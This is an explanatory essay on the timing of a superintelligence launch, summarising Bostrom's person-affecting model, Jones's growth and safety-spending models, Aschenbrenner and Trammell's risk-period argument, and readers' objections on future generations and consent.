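Bostrom himself wrote the best-known argument for putting safety before speed. His essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from the enormous number of people who could live if humanity spread to other galaxies. Every year of delay wastes some of that potential, but galaxies last for billions of years, so the waste from any realistic delay is tiny compared with the loss from extinction. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes this reasoning and calls the essay the intellectual foundation of the argument it rejects.

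The 2003 essay noted that speed matters much more to someone who counts only existing people, since those people might live to enjoy very long lives. The 2026 paper analyzes that case in detail and leaves the impersonal case for later work.

The impersonal case is easy to sketch with a similar model. Suppose the only goal is for humanity to survive and eventually launch a safe superintelligence. The cost of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first, at a rate of h a year, and it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to

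p* = h/(h + r)

If h is an illustrative 0.1% a year and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, p* is 0.9%, compared with 18.6% in the person-affecting model at the same rate of progress. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is then 29 years, instead of eight months in the person-affecting model.

On this view, a fixed gap between the launch and its benefits doesn't change the best launch date, because it lowers humanity's chance of survival by the same proportion whenever the launch takes place. Slow trials are a reason to delay the launch mainly if people care about their own lifetimes.

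### Growth, wealth and spending on safety

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2024) weighs the risk of extinction against higher incomes. In its simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. Society chooses how many years to use it before switching it off.

Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% and puts everything people have at a 1% risk. It is therefore worth continuing until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. For Americans today, Jones puts this ratio at about six. If people always value a 1% rise in consumption equally, however rich they are, the ratio rises by 0.1 for each year of AI:

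6 + 0.1T = 10, so T = 40 years

Consumption would then be 55 times as high, and people would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster as people get richer, the best choice is to use AI for only about four and a half years and accept a total extinction risk of about 4%. Bostrom points out that the tolerable risk is much higher in the version where AI also lowers death rates.

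Frictions can easily change how long AI is worth using. If weak links cut growth with AI to 5% a year but left the danger at 1%, AI would be worth using only while a year of life was worth less than five times a year's consumption. The ratio is already six, so it would not be worth starting. If frictions halved the danger as well, the best plan would be to use AI for 80 years and accept the same total risk as before.

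In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers what society should pay to make AI safer. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, it would justify spending about 5% of output every year, provided the spending removed the risk. Even allowing for uncertainty about how well the spending would work, Jones finds that at least 1% of output a year can be justified without counting future generations. That would be about $300 billion a year in the United States, or three times the amount he has called easy to justify. Researchers can't usefully spend that much in a few months, so a delay would give them time to use it.

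In *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Aschenbrenner first published alone in 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that slower growth could be dangerous. They describe a period when people can already build very destructive technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth raises the danger in the short run but shortens this period.

Suppose the period carries a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year. If it lasts 100 years, the total risk is 18%. If growth is twice as fast and the period lasts 50 years, the risk is 10%, and if frictions stretch it to 200 years, the risk is 33%. The argument works when the danger comes from living with a technology, as with nuclear weapons. It is much weaker when the danger comes from taking a particular step, such as launching a superintelligence, because going slowly does not mean taking that step more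 often. It also assumes that a richer society would spend the money on safety. The worst combination would be frictions that slowed the growth of wealth but not the development of dangerous technology.

### Objections to Bostrom's paper

The most common objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. On LessWrong, readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that nearly everyone cares whether humanity survives. One pointed out that politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people could expect happy lives. A strictly person-affecting view does not easily explain why that would be so bad.

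Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this view as the whole truth, and was examining one part of a more complicated morality. He added that real governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. That is a fair description of governments, but there are many positions between those two.

Another reader tested that middle ground by changing the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the wait before launch grew from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. In every case in Bostrom's table, the launch came at least four years later. This small concern for the future lengthened the wait more than most of the refinements Bostrom tried.

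The mathematical statistician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom answered a similar comment by saying that a patient also decides whether to have surgery, but still benefits from an analysis of the odds. The comparison doesn't fully meet the objection, because a patient can refuse surgery, while people who object to a superintelligence would still be exposed to the risk if others launched it.

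Haggstrom also fears that the paper will reach policymakers and strengthen Dario Amodei's determination to press ahead at Anthropic. A LessWrong reader was also worried, expecting people to quote the paper's surgery comparison and "swift to harbour" as vague support for going faster, even though the paper disclaims any particular policy. Bostrom replied that this was plausible and that he has no special talent for staying on message.

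Some readers objected to how the model treats bad outcomes. If launching kills each person with a 97% probability, the average result is the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that trade. Bostrom answered that the simple model only compares life expectancies, and that many people have separate objections to killing and to such unequal results.

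The model also ignores fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the 97% threshold would fall to 49%.

Others asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a longer life. Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-aging medicine would make it sensible to wait longer, and the paper includes such cases. For example, if medicine were about to slow aging by 90% within five years, about as many people would die during a 50-year wait as during a 10-year wait now. But he never estimates how likely such progress is. A smaller advance in ordinary medicine, raising the average remaining life from 40 to 100 years, would lower the threshold at a 3% discount rate from 44% to 23%, even if a superintelligence could deliver its own cures immediately.
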